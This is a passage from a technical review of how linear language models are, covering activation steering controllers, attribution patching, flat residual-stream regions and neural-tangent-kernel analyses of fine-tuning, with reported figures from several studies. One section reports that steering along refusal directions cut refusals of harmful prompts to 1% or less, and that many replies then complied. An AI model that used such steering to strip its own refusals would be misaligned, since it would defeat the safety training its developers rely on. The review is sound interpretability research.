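In their other test, the team measured the remainder while the controller was running. They estimated L at each layer of Gemma 2 2B from the largest remainder they observed, used it to bound how far the activation could deviate from its intended path, and compared that bound with the deviations in ten steered runs. The deviations stayed within the bound at every layer. Because the bound follows by algebra once L is large enough, this mainly shows that values of L estimated from some runs are also large enough for others.

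The result also describes a model in which the controller pushes the activation back towards its path at every layer. The relevant gain is therefore that of the layer and the controller together, which can be below 1 even if the layer's own gain is above 1, as in the first row of the table above. So the result does not show how far a first-order prediction would drift after a single push with no later corrections.

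The bound became looser on jailbreak prompts and on prompts in another language, where the linearisation error was larger, although the actual deviations stayed stable. Jacobians also matched better within a set of similar prompts than between sets, such as programming prompts and jailbreaks. A linearisation that works on ordinary prompts may therefore be less accurate on the prompts that matter most for safety research.

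### Steering with linearised layers

Skifstad and colleagues tested the controller on eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared it with several earlier methods and with a simpler controller that had the same targets but didn't use Jacobians. The comparison with the simpler controller is the most informative about linearity. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

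| Model | Unsteered | Controller without Jacobians | Controller with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, the simpler controller generally reduced toxicity more than the one using Jacobians at low and moderate settings. The Jacobians helped at strong settings, where the simpler controller often made the text incoherent. A linear approximation should be least accurate at strong settings, so this is not the pattern we would expect if the benefit came from accurate first-order predictions. The team attributes the benefit to their controller's design, which aims to use the smallest corrections that reach the target and so preserves the text.

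On questions about common misconceptions, the controller with Jacobians raised Llama 3 8B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 46 to 64, while the simpler controller raised it to 63. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the simpler controller reached 61 and the one with Jacobians reached 76, but the latter also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 79% to 72%.

For refusal, using Jacobians made little difference. Without steering, five chat models refused 82% to 100% of 104 harmful prompts, as measured by stock refusal phrases. Controllers with and without Jacobians both reduced this to 1% or less. A classifier judged that 14% to 86% of replies complied with the request when the controller used Jacobians, and 16% to 88% when it did not. Many replies therefore neither refused nor complied, especially in Gemma 2 9B. Skifstad and colleagues infer that the representations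 of "not refusing" and "complying" at the last token are related but not interchangeable. Since the controller without Jacobians worked about as well, the result is not evidence that the layers respond linearly.

Some difference between two groups' average activations can remain even when steering acts on every layer. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied a correction proportional to the current difference and measured how much of the initial difference remained at each layer. In both a randomly initialised 150-layer model and Qwen 2.5 3B, the remaining difference shrank at first but levelled off above zero.

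Under the error recursion, if each layer keeps a fraction g of the deviation and adds a constant disturbance w, the deviation settles at w/(1 − g) rather than at zero. With g = 0.8, it settles at 5w. The disturbance could come from layer remainders or from anything else the controller does not model. Adding a term that accumulates past deviations brought the remaining deviation close to zero.

### The layers that refusal directions come from

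Jacobians vary most between prompts in the intermediate layers, where researchers also usually find the most effective refusal directions. Marshall and colleagues intervened near the middle of each model, and steering worked best at layer 15 of the 28-layer model mentioned earlier. A slope measured on one prompt may therefore transfer less well to other prompts at these layers than near the start or end of the network.

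Alignment could be weaker in these layers even if they are no more curved than the others. The activations of different prompts may be further apart there, so the Jacobian could change more between prompts at the same curvature. A layer could also respond perfectly linearly to the last token's activation on every prompt but with different slopes, because attention also uses the earlier tokens, which differ between prompts.

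A layer can be nearly linear around each prompt and still have a different slope at the next prompt. This helps to reconcile the low alignment with the small errors that Patrawala and colleagues found. The corrections they studied are strongest in the first two-thirds of a model, so their measurements include intermediate layers.

Steering for refusal is more like switching prompts than making a small perturbation, because adding the difference in means r shifts an activation by the whole distance between the harmless and harmful averages. Suppose the refusal log-odds rise with a slope of 1 per unit of distance at the harmless average and 3 at the harmful average, and the slope changes steadily in between. The true change then averages 2 per unit. A first-order prediction from the harmless end gives half the true change, and one from the harmful end gives 1.5 times the true change. Comparing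 the slopes at the two ends is therefore a simple check on whether a single gradient is good enough, although the slope could still vary in between even if the two ends match.

### Estimating an effect from one gradient

Attribution patching relies on a single gradient for exactly this kind of move. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one prompt, replace one of its activations with the corresponding activation from another prompt, and record how the output changes. Testing 32 layers at 50 token positions this way takes 1,600 runs. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect with

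(h_B − h_A)·∂f/∂h,

where h_A and h_B are the activations on the two prompts and the gradient comes from the first. For refusal, f could be the refusal log-odds, with a harmless prompt as A and a harmful one as B. The method needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues described two ways the first-order approximation goes wrong, both of which can make an important component look unimportant. One occurs when the attention softmax is saturated. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with values 10 and 0, and the first token's score is higher by 6. The head gives the first token a weight of 99.8%, so its output is 9.98. If patching removes the difference in scores, the weights become equal and the output falls to 5. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.15,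 about a thirtieth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the attention weights instead of approximating them.

The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly raises the output by 3 and also causes a later layer to lower it. If the gradient puts the later layer's effect at −2.9, the estimated total is 0.1. But if that layer saturates and lowers the output by only 1, the true total is 2. The gradient has overestimated the later layer's effect about threefold, which makes the estimated total 20 times too small. To reduce this risk, the team repeated the gradient calculation with different layers' contributions blocked.

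More recent findings by Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation may be common. When an eigenvalue is near −1, the next layer nearly cancels a perturbation to first order, so the net effect depends heavily on the remainder. The weakening they saw at large α is the kind of saturation that would make the estimate fail.

### Flat regions with sharp edges

Taking the gradient at the starting point is riskier still if the output stays almost constant over a wide area and then changes abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this pattern. They moved gradually between activations from different prompts after the first layer and measured how the output changed. Trained models had large regions where small changes hardly affected the output, but similarly small changes at the boundaries had a large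 effect. Randomly initialised models had no such regions. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models, and dissimilar prompts occupied different regions.

Suppose t measures how far an activation has moved from one prompt to another, from 0 to 1, and the output follows the steep curve

1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))).

The full move raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1. Extrapolating from the slope at t = 0 gives a rise of 0.0009, while extrapolating from the slope at the midpoint gives a rise of 5. Each slope is accurate for small changes around its own point, but neither gives the right result for the full move.

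Successive layers could produce flat regions by correcting a perturbation, since little of it would remain at the end if each layer shrank it. Near a boundary, the combined gain of the layers would have to be much larger than 1. A reassuring average gain, or average alignment between Jacobians, could therefore obscure the few places where the output changes most.

If refused and answered prompts lay in different regions, steering would have little effect at first and then change the reply abruptly, even on the log-odds scale. But Janiak and colleagues did not study refusal specifically, and their perturbations passed through almost the entire network. Steering along a refusal direction in the middle of a model leaves fewer layers in which a sharp boundary could form. Measuring the refusal log-odds at several points between the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts would show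 whether one forms.

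## What neural tangent kernel theory assumes

The measurements so far concern changes in a model's activations, whereas neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory concerns changes in its weights. The theory starts from a formula for one small training step, which requires only a first-order expansion. Extending that formula to a whole training run requires much stronger assumptions. Researchers first proved that these assumptions can hold for networks with random starting weights, not for pretrained language models.

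### One step of training

Let fᵢ be the refusal log-odds on prompt i, and let ∇fᵢ be its gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose the model trains on another prompt, j, with a loss ℓ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is χⱼ∇fⱼ, where χⱼ = dℓ/dfⱼ. Malladi and colleagues call χⱼ the output derivative. It is negative when more refusal would lower the loss.

Gradient descent moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the loss. With a learning rate of η, the change is

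Δθ = −ηχⱼ∇fⱼ.

To first order, this changes the score on prompt i by ∇fᵢ·Δθ. Substituting the update gives

Δfᵢ ≈ −ηχⱼK(i, j), where K(i, j) = ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ.

K(i, j) is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weight changes would raise both scores and zero when the two gradients are perpendicular.

Suppose the kernel is 1 between a harmful prompt A and itself, 0.9 between A and a second harmful prompt B, and 0.1 between A and a harmless prompt C. A training step on A that raises the log-odds of refusing A by 0.5 then raises the log-odds of refusing B by 0.45 and of refusing C by 0.05, even though the step did not use B or C.

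The derivation so far holds for any smooth model and does not require a wide network or random weights. The empirical NTK at the model's current weights predicts the effect of a small enough step.

### From a constant kernel to kernel regression

Over many steps, the gradients change. In the earlier toy model, where the score is θ²h, the kernel between two prompts with activations h and h′ is 4θ²hh′. This kernel quadruples as θ goes from 1 to 2, so a prediction based on the initial kernel gets steadily worse.

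If the kernel does stay constant, every step on prompt j adds some multiple of K(i, j) to the score on prompt i. After any number of steps,

fᵢ(end) = fᵢ(start) + Σⱼ αⱼK(i, j),

with one coefficient αⱼ for each training prompt. Training with a squared loss until the error is zero then amounts to solving a set of linear equations for these coefficients, which is kernel regression.

For example, suppose training should raise the score of A by 4 and leave that of C unchanged, and the kernel between C and itself is also 1. The equations are

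α_A + 0.1α_C = 4 and 0.1α_A + α_C = 0,

which give α_A = 4.04 and α_C = −0.40. If the kernel between B and C is 0.1, the score of B rises by 0.9 × 4.04 − 0.1 × 0.40, or about 3.6. We can compute this without running any training, which is much of the theory's appeal.

A constant kernel also determines how quickly the model learns. Under a squared loss, the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that the slowest rate therefore depends on the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose one prompt asks how to kill a person and another asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.9 with the other. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 for changing both scores together and 0.1 for moving them apart, so the model would learn to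 refuse both prompts 19 times as fast as it learned to tell them apart.

Kernel regression can therefore learn any pattern that its matrix allows, but it cannot change which prompts count as similar. In a network that learns features, the kernel value between these two prompts might fall from 0.9 to 0.2 during training, after which training on one would affect the other much less.

### How width can hold the kernel still

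Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They studied fully connected networks with random starting weights and let the number of neurons in every hidden layer go to infinity. In that limit, the kernel no longer depends on which random weights the network started with, and it stays constant during gradient descent up to any fixed training time.

A network with one hidden layer shows why width helps but is not enough on its own. The network has n = 10,000 neurons, each with a starting weight of about 1, and adds up their outputs with random signs. The sum needs a multiplier to keep the output at a reasonable size. The NTK results use 1/√n, but 1/n is also possible if the learning rate is n times as large. The table shows what happens in each case when training raises the output by 1, assuming each neuron's activation function has a slope of 1 at the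 start and a second derivative of at most 1.

| | Multiplier 1/√n | Multiplier 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one neuron on the output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in each weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| First-order change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Largest possible second-order change | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Both networks are equally wide. With the first multiplier, each weight moves by only 1% of its starting size, but the 10,000 small changes add up to a large effect. The neurons respond almost linearly to changes this small. With the second multiplier, every weight has to move by about as much as its starting value, and the curvature of the neurons' response can matter a great deal.

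Chizat and colleagues showed in their work on lazy training that what matters is a ratio, which has a simple derivation. Let R be the error that training has to remove, D the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and H the size of its second derivative. Removing the error takes a move of about R/D. Over that distance the gradient changes by about HR/D, which as a fraction of the gradient is

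HR/D².

For R = 1, this ratio is 0.01 with the first multiplier and 1 with the second. A narrow network can also be in the kernel regime. If its initial output is zero, multiplying the output by 100 makes D and H 100 times as large and leaves R unchanged, which divides the ratio by 100. A larger initial error makes the ratio larger, so the same network can be in the kernel regime for a small correction and outside it for a large one.

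Lee, Xiao and colleagues' 2019 theorem, which compares wide networks with their linearisations, also assumes that training uses a squared loss, gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel. Under these conditions, the gap between a network of width n and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the width halves the upper bound on the gap.

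### Why the output has to be linear

In 2020, Liu, Zhu and Belkin argued that wide networks are nearly linear in their weights because the second derivative shrinks as the width grows while the gradient does not, as in the first column of the table. They rejected a common explanation of the kernel regime, that the weights hardly move, because a function that is exactly linear in its weights has a constant kernel however far the weights move.

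They also proved that the kernel does not stay constant if the network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, even at infinite width. For refusal, this means that the kernel may be constant for the log-odds but not for the probability. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The kernel of a prompt with itself contains the square of this derivative, so training that raises a prompt's refusal probability from 50% to 95% shrinks its probability kernel by a factor of almost 28, even if the log-odds are linear in the weights. The refusal log-odds are therefore the better quantity for an NTK analysis.

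### Feature learning at infinite width

In 2021, Yang and Hu extended the comparison of multipliers to deep networks. They let the learning rate and each layer's multiplier and initial weights scale as powers of the width n, and asked which combinations work as n goes to infinity. For a combination to work, the output must not explode and training must still be able to change it. In every combination that works, training changes the entries of the hidden activations in proportion to n⁻ʳ, for some r ≥ 0.

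Training changes a network's activations by an amount that scales as n^(−r), where n is the network's width. If r is above zero, these changes vanish as the network gets wider, and training follows a fixed kernel. If r is zero, the changes do not shrink with width, and the network learns features however wide it is. No usable scaling gives both a fixed kernel and feature learning in the limit. The original NTK results use a scaling with r = ½. At a width of 8,192, n^(−½) is about 0.011, so the activations would change by about 1%, give or take a constant factor. Yang and Hu also constructed a scaling with r = 0 in which every layer learns as much as it can without making the network unstable. Yang and colleagues later adapted it to transformers trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

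The size of modern models is not evidence that they train in the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues say that the gradients of large models change in practical pretraining, so a fixed kernel poorly describes how such models acquire their abilities. This does not settle whether a fixed kernel can describe a short period of fine-tuning afterwards.

### Depth relative to width

The classical theorems hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica studied fully connected networks in which both grow together, using the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved in 2019 that the kernel's random variation at the start of training grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. The expected change in the kernel after the first training step depends on this ratio in a similar way. If the ratio does not approach zero, the kernel never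 becomes fully predictable or constant, however wide the network is.

The exponential comes from multiplying many random factors. Suppose each layer multiplies the kernel by an independent factor with mean 1 and variance 1/n. After L layers, the product has variance (1 + 1/n)ᴸ − 1, or about e^(L/n) − 1.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and activations with 8,192 entries, so its ratio of depth to width is about 0.01. In this simplified calculation, the kernel's standard deviation would be about 10% of its average, compared with about 130% for a network as deep as it is wide. By this measure, large language models are much closer to the wide limit than to the regime where depth dominates, although a ratio of 0.01 does not mean an error of 1%.

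There are several reasons not to apply the number directly to a pretrained transformer. Depth is ambiguous because the attention and MLP blocks in each layer both pass the signal through at least two weight matrices in turn. Counting matrices instead of layers raises the ratio to 0.04 or more. Width also varies within the model. Each attention head works with vectors of only 128 entries, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin found that a single narrow layer can prevent a wide network from becoming linear. The heads work in parallel, though, so they are not quite that kind of bottleneck. Residual connections probably help, since a layer that adds a small correction multiplies the signal by a factor close to 1.

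Hanin and Nica's result is an average over random weights, and it assumes a particular starting scale for them. Pretraining adjusts each layer's weights to work with those of the other layers, so the layers' weights are no longer independent. A small ratio of depth to width therefore removes one objection to using the kernel on large models, but it does not show that the kernel stays constant during fine-tuning.

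### Starting from pretrained weights

Malladi and colleagues extend the theory to models that have already learned features. They ask whether fine-tuning meets the two conditions introduced earlier, that each step is close to linear and that the gradients stay as they were before fine-tuning. Their answer depends on the output derivative χ, which measures how sensitive the loss still is to changes in the model's output.

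They illustrate the idea with a three-layer network that has no nonlinear activation functions and a frozen last layer. One step of gradient descent changes the weights of each of the other two layers by an amount proportional to χ. Each change on its own affects the output in proportion to χ. But the network multiplies the two layers together, so the output also changes by a term that contains the product of both weight changes and is proportional to χ². If the constants in front are equal, this extra term is as large as the first-order effect when χ is 1, but only 1% of it when χ is 0.01. A model that already nearly fits the training data can therefore stay in the kernel regime, even if it learned features throughout pretraining.

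To turn this into a theorem, they call a task *natural* if the output derivative χ on every training example goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider, meaning that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task perfectly. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task satisfies both conditions in the infinite-width limit. If χ shrinks in proportion to n⁻ᵈ, this has the same effect as reducing the learning rate by that factor, which raises Yang and Hu's number r by d. A model with r = 0 in pretraining then has r = d in fine-tuning, which puts it in the kernel regime.

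The theorem applies to almost any architecture, including transformers, but it also requires the number of training steps to stay fixed as the width grows. The task must use the model's existing output layer, with a prompt that turns it into predicting a missing word, because a new output layer with random weights would start with large errors at any width. The theorem covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training two thin matrices in place of each full weight matrix, if their rank grows in proportion to the width. In practice, people often use a small fixed rank such as 8.

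The theorem assumes that the model's outputs stay bounded as it gets wider, which fits awkwardly with how developers train language models. With a squared loss, a bounded output can match its target exactly, so the derivative of the loss can reach zero. But with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the derivative approaches zero only if the log-odds of the right answer grow without limit. For cross-entropy, the theorem is therefore better read as explaining why small errors favour the kernel regime than as describing a limit that a model could reach.

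The team also checked whether the output derivative falls with width. They compared two versions of the language model RoBERTa, 768 and 1,024 entries wide, on nine tasks. The average derivative fell on four tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. The wider model was also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, but it gives little support to the assumption that the tasks were natural.

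### Is learning to refuse a natural task?

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with 5% probability, and developers train it to refuse. With cross-entropy, the output derivative is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal, so it starts at −0.95, close to its maximum size of 1. Raising the probability to 95% requires the log-odds to rise by 5.9, from −2.9 to 2.9.

Making the model wider would not obviously help. A wider model may predict text and follow instructions better, but if its pretraining favours answering, it may just answer more competently. Training a model to refuse requests it would otherwise answer, or to answer requests it now refuses, therefore does not meet the natural-task condition.

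Other kinds of safety training come closer:

| Training goal | Refusal probability at the start | Output derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request the model usually answers | 5% | −0.95 |
| Refuse a borderline request more reliably | 50% | −0.50 |
| Strengthen an existing refusal | 95% | −0.05 |
| Keep answering a harmless request | 2% | 0.02 |

The condition covers every training example, so a dataset with all four kinds fails it because of the first two. A different prompt could make the task more natural, since a capable model may already refuse most harmful requests if developers put an instruction to decline them before each one. But safety training is usually meant to make a model refuse without being told to.

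According to Malladi and colleagues, in the infinite-width limit, fine-tuning will not show kernel behaviour if the model learned features in pretraining and the output derivative does not shrink, because fine-tuning is then mathematically no different from more pretraining. A lower learning rate does not help if training then takes proportionally more steps to produce the same change in the output.

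The theorem also describes fine-tuning that hardly alters the model's outputs, whereas a rise of 5.9 in the log-odds is a large change. Each step changes the output by an amount proportional to χ, and the number of steps is fixed, so the total change goes to zero along with χ. The theorem is still informative, because the error of the linear approximation goes to zero faster than the change does.

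None of this proves that a real model leaves the kernel regime when it learns to refuse. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, its average output derivative started at 0.32, far from zero, yet the fine-tuning met the team's criteria for kernel behaviour. A model of finite width can be roughly linear without meeting the theorem's conditions, so whether refusal training stays in the kernel regime has to be measured.

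### A different kernel for Adam

The formula K(i, j) = ∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight according to the recent sizes of its gradient. Early in training with a small learning rate, this is close to keeping only the sign of each entry, so that every weight moves by the same amount. Substituting such an update into the first-order expansion, Malladi's team obtained

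Δfᵢ ≈ −η·sign(χⱼ)·(∇fᵢ·sign(∇fⱼ)).

The new kernel can give very different results from the ordinary one for which prompts affect each other. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (4, 0.1) on prompt A and (0.1, 4) on prompt B. The ordinary kernel is 16.01 between A and itself and 0.8 between A and B, so a gradient descent step on A changes B's score only 5% as much as A's. The sign-based kernel uses the signs of A's gradient, (1, 1), in place of the gradient itself, so both values are 4.1 and the same training changes both scores equally. Someone using the kernel for plain gradient descent could therefore predict that a refusal will survive a fine-tuning run when, under Adam, it will not.

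Unlike the standard kernel, the sign-based kernel is also asymmetric, so training on one prompt can affect another more than the reverse. If the gradients are (3, 1) on one prompt and (1, −1) on another, the kernel is 3 − 1 = 2 for the effect on the first prompt of training on the second, but 1 − 1 = 0 for the reverse. Ordinary kernel regression requires a symmetric kernel, so the team needed a different solver and also tested a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients.

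Because only the sign of χ appears in the formula, a prompt that the model already handles almost perfectly produces as large a step as one that it gets wrong. The natural-task theorem therefore holds only if the learning rate shrinks along with χ. Malladi's team assumes this, and points out that the best learning rates for fine-tuning tend to be lower than those for pretraining. The derivation also treats prompts one at a time. With several prompts in a batch, the optimiser sums their gradients before taking signs, so the batch's effect is no longer the sum of each prompt's separate effect. The sign approximation also covers only early training. Littwin and Yang, in work that the team cites, found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

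### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Developers could constrain fine-tuning to keep it close to linear. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to a squared loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values. The analysis treats training as continuous, with time t equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

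Let R be the size of the initial error over the whole training set, G the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, and H the fastest rate at which their gradient can change. The weights can then move by at most

2GR(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

This distance levels off at 2GR/λ, whereas without a penalty the limit grows in proportion to time. From it, the team derives a bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a linearised model:

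gap ≤ 2G²R·(4HR/λ + 1)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

As λ goes to zero, the formula becomes 4G²HR²t². This is sensible for ordinary training, since it is zero if the model has no curvature and grows with the square of the training time and of the initial error. As λ goes to infinity, the formula becomes 2G²Rt. This is not zero, even though an infinite penalty would stop the weights from moving, and a model whose weights do not move matches its first-order expansion.

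This is because the proof applies the penalty only to the fine-tuned model, while the linearised model trains without one. When λ is very large, the bound therefore compares a frozen model with one that is free to learn, and the gap it allows is just the distance the linearised model could have moved.

The table gives the values of the formulas for G = 1, R = 1 and t = 0.5. The last column gives the error of the first-order expansion at the fine-tuned model's own weights, which is at most ½H times the square of the distance moved.

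| Penalty λ | Furthest the weights can move | Bound on the gap, H = 0.1 | Bound on the gap, H = 4 | Expansion error, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 2.1 | 0.08 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the curvature is low, a stronger penalty makes the bound worse, because the difference between the two training objectives matters more than the curvature. A very large penalty gives a tighter bound than no penalty only if 2HRt is greater than 1. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that increasing λ brings diminishing returns, which they attribute to the "+ 1" in the formula.

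Some of these values are also too large to be informative. Neither model's error can grow above its initial size R during training, so their outputs can never differ by more than 2R, which is 2 in this example. The bound for H = 4 is above 2 in the first three rows. For a very large penalty, the bound exceeds 2R once t exceeds 1/G². By then, the linearised model may have learned only the part of the task with the largest eigenvalue, so the formula gives no useful bound for a run that continues until the model has learned the rest.

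The expansion error in the last column falls towards zero as λ rises. This guarantee follows from the paper's limit on how far the weights move, and it is the more useful one for predicting a change in refusal from a gradient at the starting weights. But a penalty strong enough to guarantee linearity can be too strong to let the model learn a new refusal. The outputs change at most G times as fast as the weights, so they can change by no more than 2G²R/λ in total. With G = 1 and λ = 10, that is a fifth of the initial error.

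Using these guarantees in practice also requires knowing G and H near the pretrained weights. To check that the constants are reasonable, the team changed RoBERTa's weights by various distances and measured, at each distance, how fast the output changed from one input text to another. This rate rose only slightly with distance. But these measurements do not test G and H, which describe how the output and its gradient respond to changes in the weights rather than the input.

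## Whether language-model fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime

Tests of kernel behaviour in language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters have given mixed results, depending on how far training moves the model and on what the researchers measure.

### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers use three main tests:

- Kernel regression: compute the kernel at the pretrained weights, solve the regression, and compare its accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning.
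- Linearised model: fine-tune as usual, put the resulting weight change into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights, and compare the prediction with the fine-tuned model.
- Kernel change: compute the kernel before and after fine-tuning and compare the entries.

Malladi and colleagues treat success at kernel regression as necessary but not sufficient for kernel behaviour. Success shows that the gradients at the pretrained weights contain enough information to solve the task. But kernel regression doesn't track the fine-tuning run, which may reach the same accuracy in a different way.

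The earlier toy model, with the score θ²h, shows how far the tests can disagree. Training on one prompt with h = 2 moves θ from 1 to 2, which raises that prompt's score from 2 to 8 and quadruples every entry of the kernel. Kernel regression fitted to that prompt gives exactly the right score for every other prompt, because the kernel and the true change are both proportional to h. The linearised model predicts 6 instead of 8 for the training prompt, so it recovers two-thirds of the improvement.

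### RoBERTa on fourteen tasks

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that kernel regression came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image-recognition tasks. Malladi's team then applied all three tests to RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data.

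They chose a threshold for each test by hand:

| Test | Threshold for passing |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression | At least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance |
| Linearised model | At least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning |
| Kernel change | Average relative change in the entries below 2.0 |

By these criteria, kernel regression solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 consistently showed kernel behaviour. Elsewhere in the paper, the team reports that kernel regression came within 10% of fine-tuning at both sample sizes on only 10 tasks.

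The thresholds are lenient. On a set of customer reviews, the pretrained model scored 86.2% before fine-tuning, already more than 90% of the 93–94% it scored afterward. A relative change of 2.0 means an entry has tripled, so a kernel can change a great deal and still count as fixed. Malladi and colleagues urge readers to look at the underlying figures instead of relying on the thresholds.

Those figures show how broadly the term "linearised" can be used. The table gives accuracies for five of the tasks after fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class. The last column is the linearised model's improvement divided by the fine-tuned model's.

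| Task | Pretrained | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (question and sentence) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

Both SST-2 and SST-5 pass the threshold, although the linear prediction misses about a third of the improvement on SST-5. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, the linearised model scored 43.6%, which is worse than predicting no change.

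Two models can also have the same accuracy but different log-odds. Suppose that, for a positive review, fine-tuning raises the log-odds of the correct label from −1 to 5, while the linearised model raises them only to 1. Both classify the review correctly, but the linearised model reproduces only a third of the change. Comparing log-odds would be a stricter test.

In the runs with Adam and 64 examples per class, the kernel's entries changed by an average of 34% on SST-2, 59% on MNLI and 62% on SNLI. All three are far below the 200% threshold, so the test for kernel change doesn't distinguish the task that the linearised model reproduces well from the two that it doesn't.

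### Why some tasks failed

Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts. Their theory requires the prompt to turn the task into something like pretraining, and these prompts do so badly:

- TREC asks for the type of a question, but the prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question.
- MNLI and SNLI ask how two sentences are related. Putting "Maybe" between them often gives an ungrammatical result.
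- QNLI puts "Yes" or "No" after a question that often has no yes-or-no answer.
- MPQA adds "It was great" or "It was terrible" to fragments of one or two words.

Changing the prompt while keeping the task the same gives better evidence for this explanation. With the normal prompt and 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% on SST-2 and kernel regression reached 88.3%. When the team removed "It was" from the prompt, leaving only a blank after the review, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but kernel regression fell to 78.3%. The model could learn the task with either prompt, but with the poorer one it apparently had to change its gradients.

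The explanation doesn't account for every task. RTE, another entailment task, has the same prompt format as QNLI, and the pretrained model was close to guessing on both, yet only RTE is among the eight successes. The initial size of the output derivative, which is central to the theory, doesn't separate successes from failures either. It averaged 0.38 and 0.48 on the failed tasks, MPQA and QNLI, and 0.49 and 0.56 on two paraphrase tasks that succeeded. The team describes the entailment results as unexplained.

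Kernel behaviour can also depend on the training run. Kernel regression solved AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task within the kernel regime, but that the most accurate run used a larger one.

More training data sometimes widened the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression. On MRPC, one of the paraphrase tasks, fine-tuning with plain gradient descent beat kernel regression by 0.5 points with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. On TREC, the gap narrowed from 24 points to 9. Results from a few dozen examples therefore don't reliably predict results from thousands.

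### Holding the weights near their starting point

Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights should make fine-tuning more linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested this on the same 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model, using LoRA with a rank of 8. They trained with cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, although their theory assumes a squared loss and plain gradient descent. The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models. The CoLA task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

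| Penalty λ | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% |
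| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |

The weights moved further each time the penalty fell. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that the gap to the linearised model also grows as the penalty falls, but on SST-2 it peaks at 3.40 and then shrinks to 2.79 with no penalty, and on CoLA it goes up and down. The strongest penalty gives the smallest gap on both tasks, with some loss of accuracy, so the general claim holds only for strong penalties.

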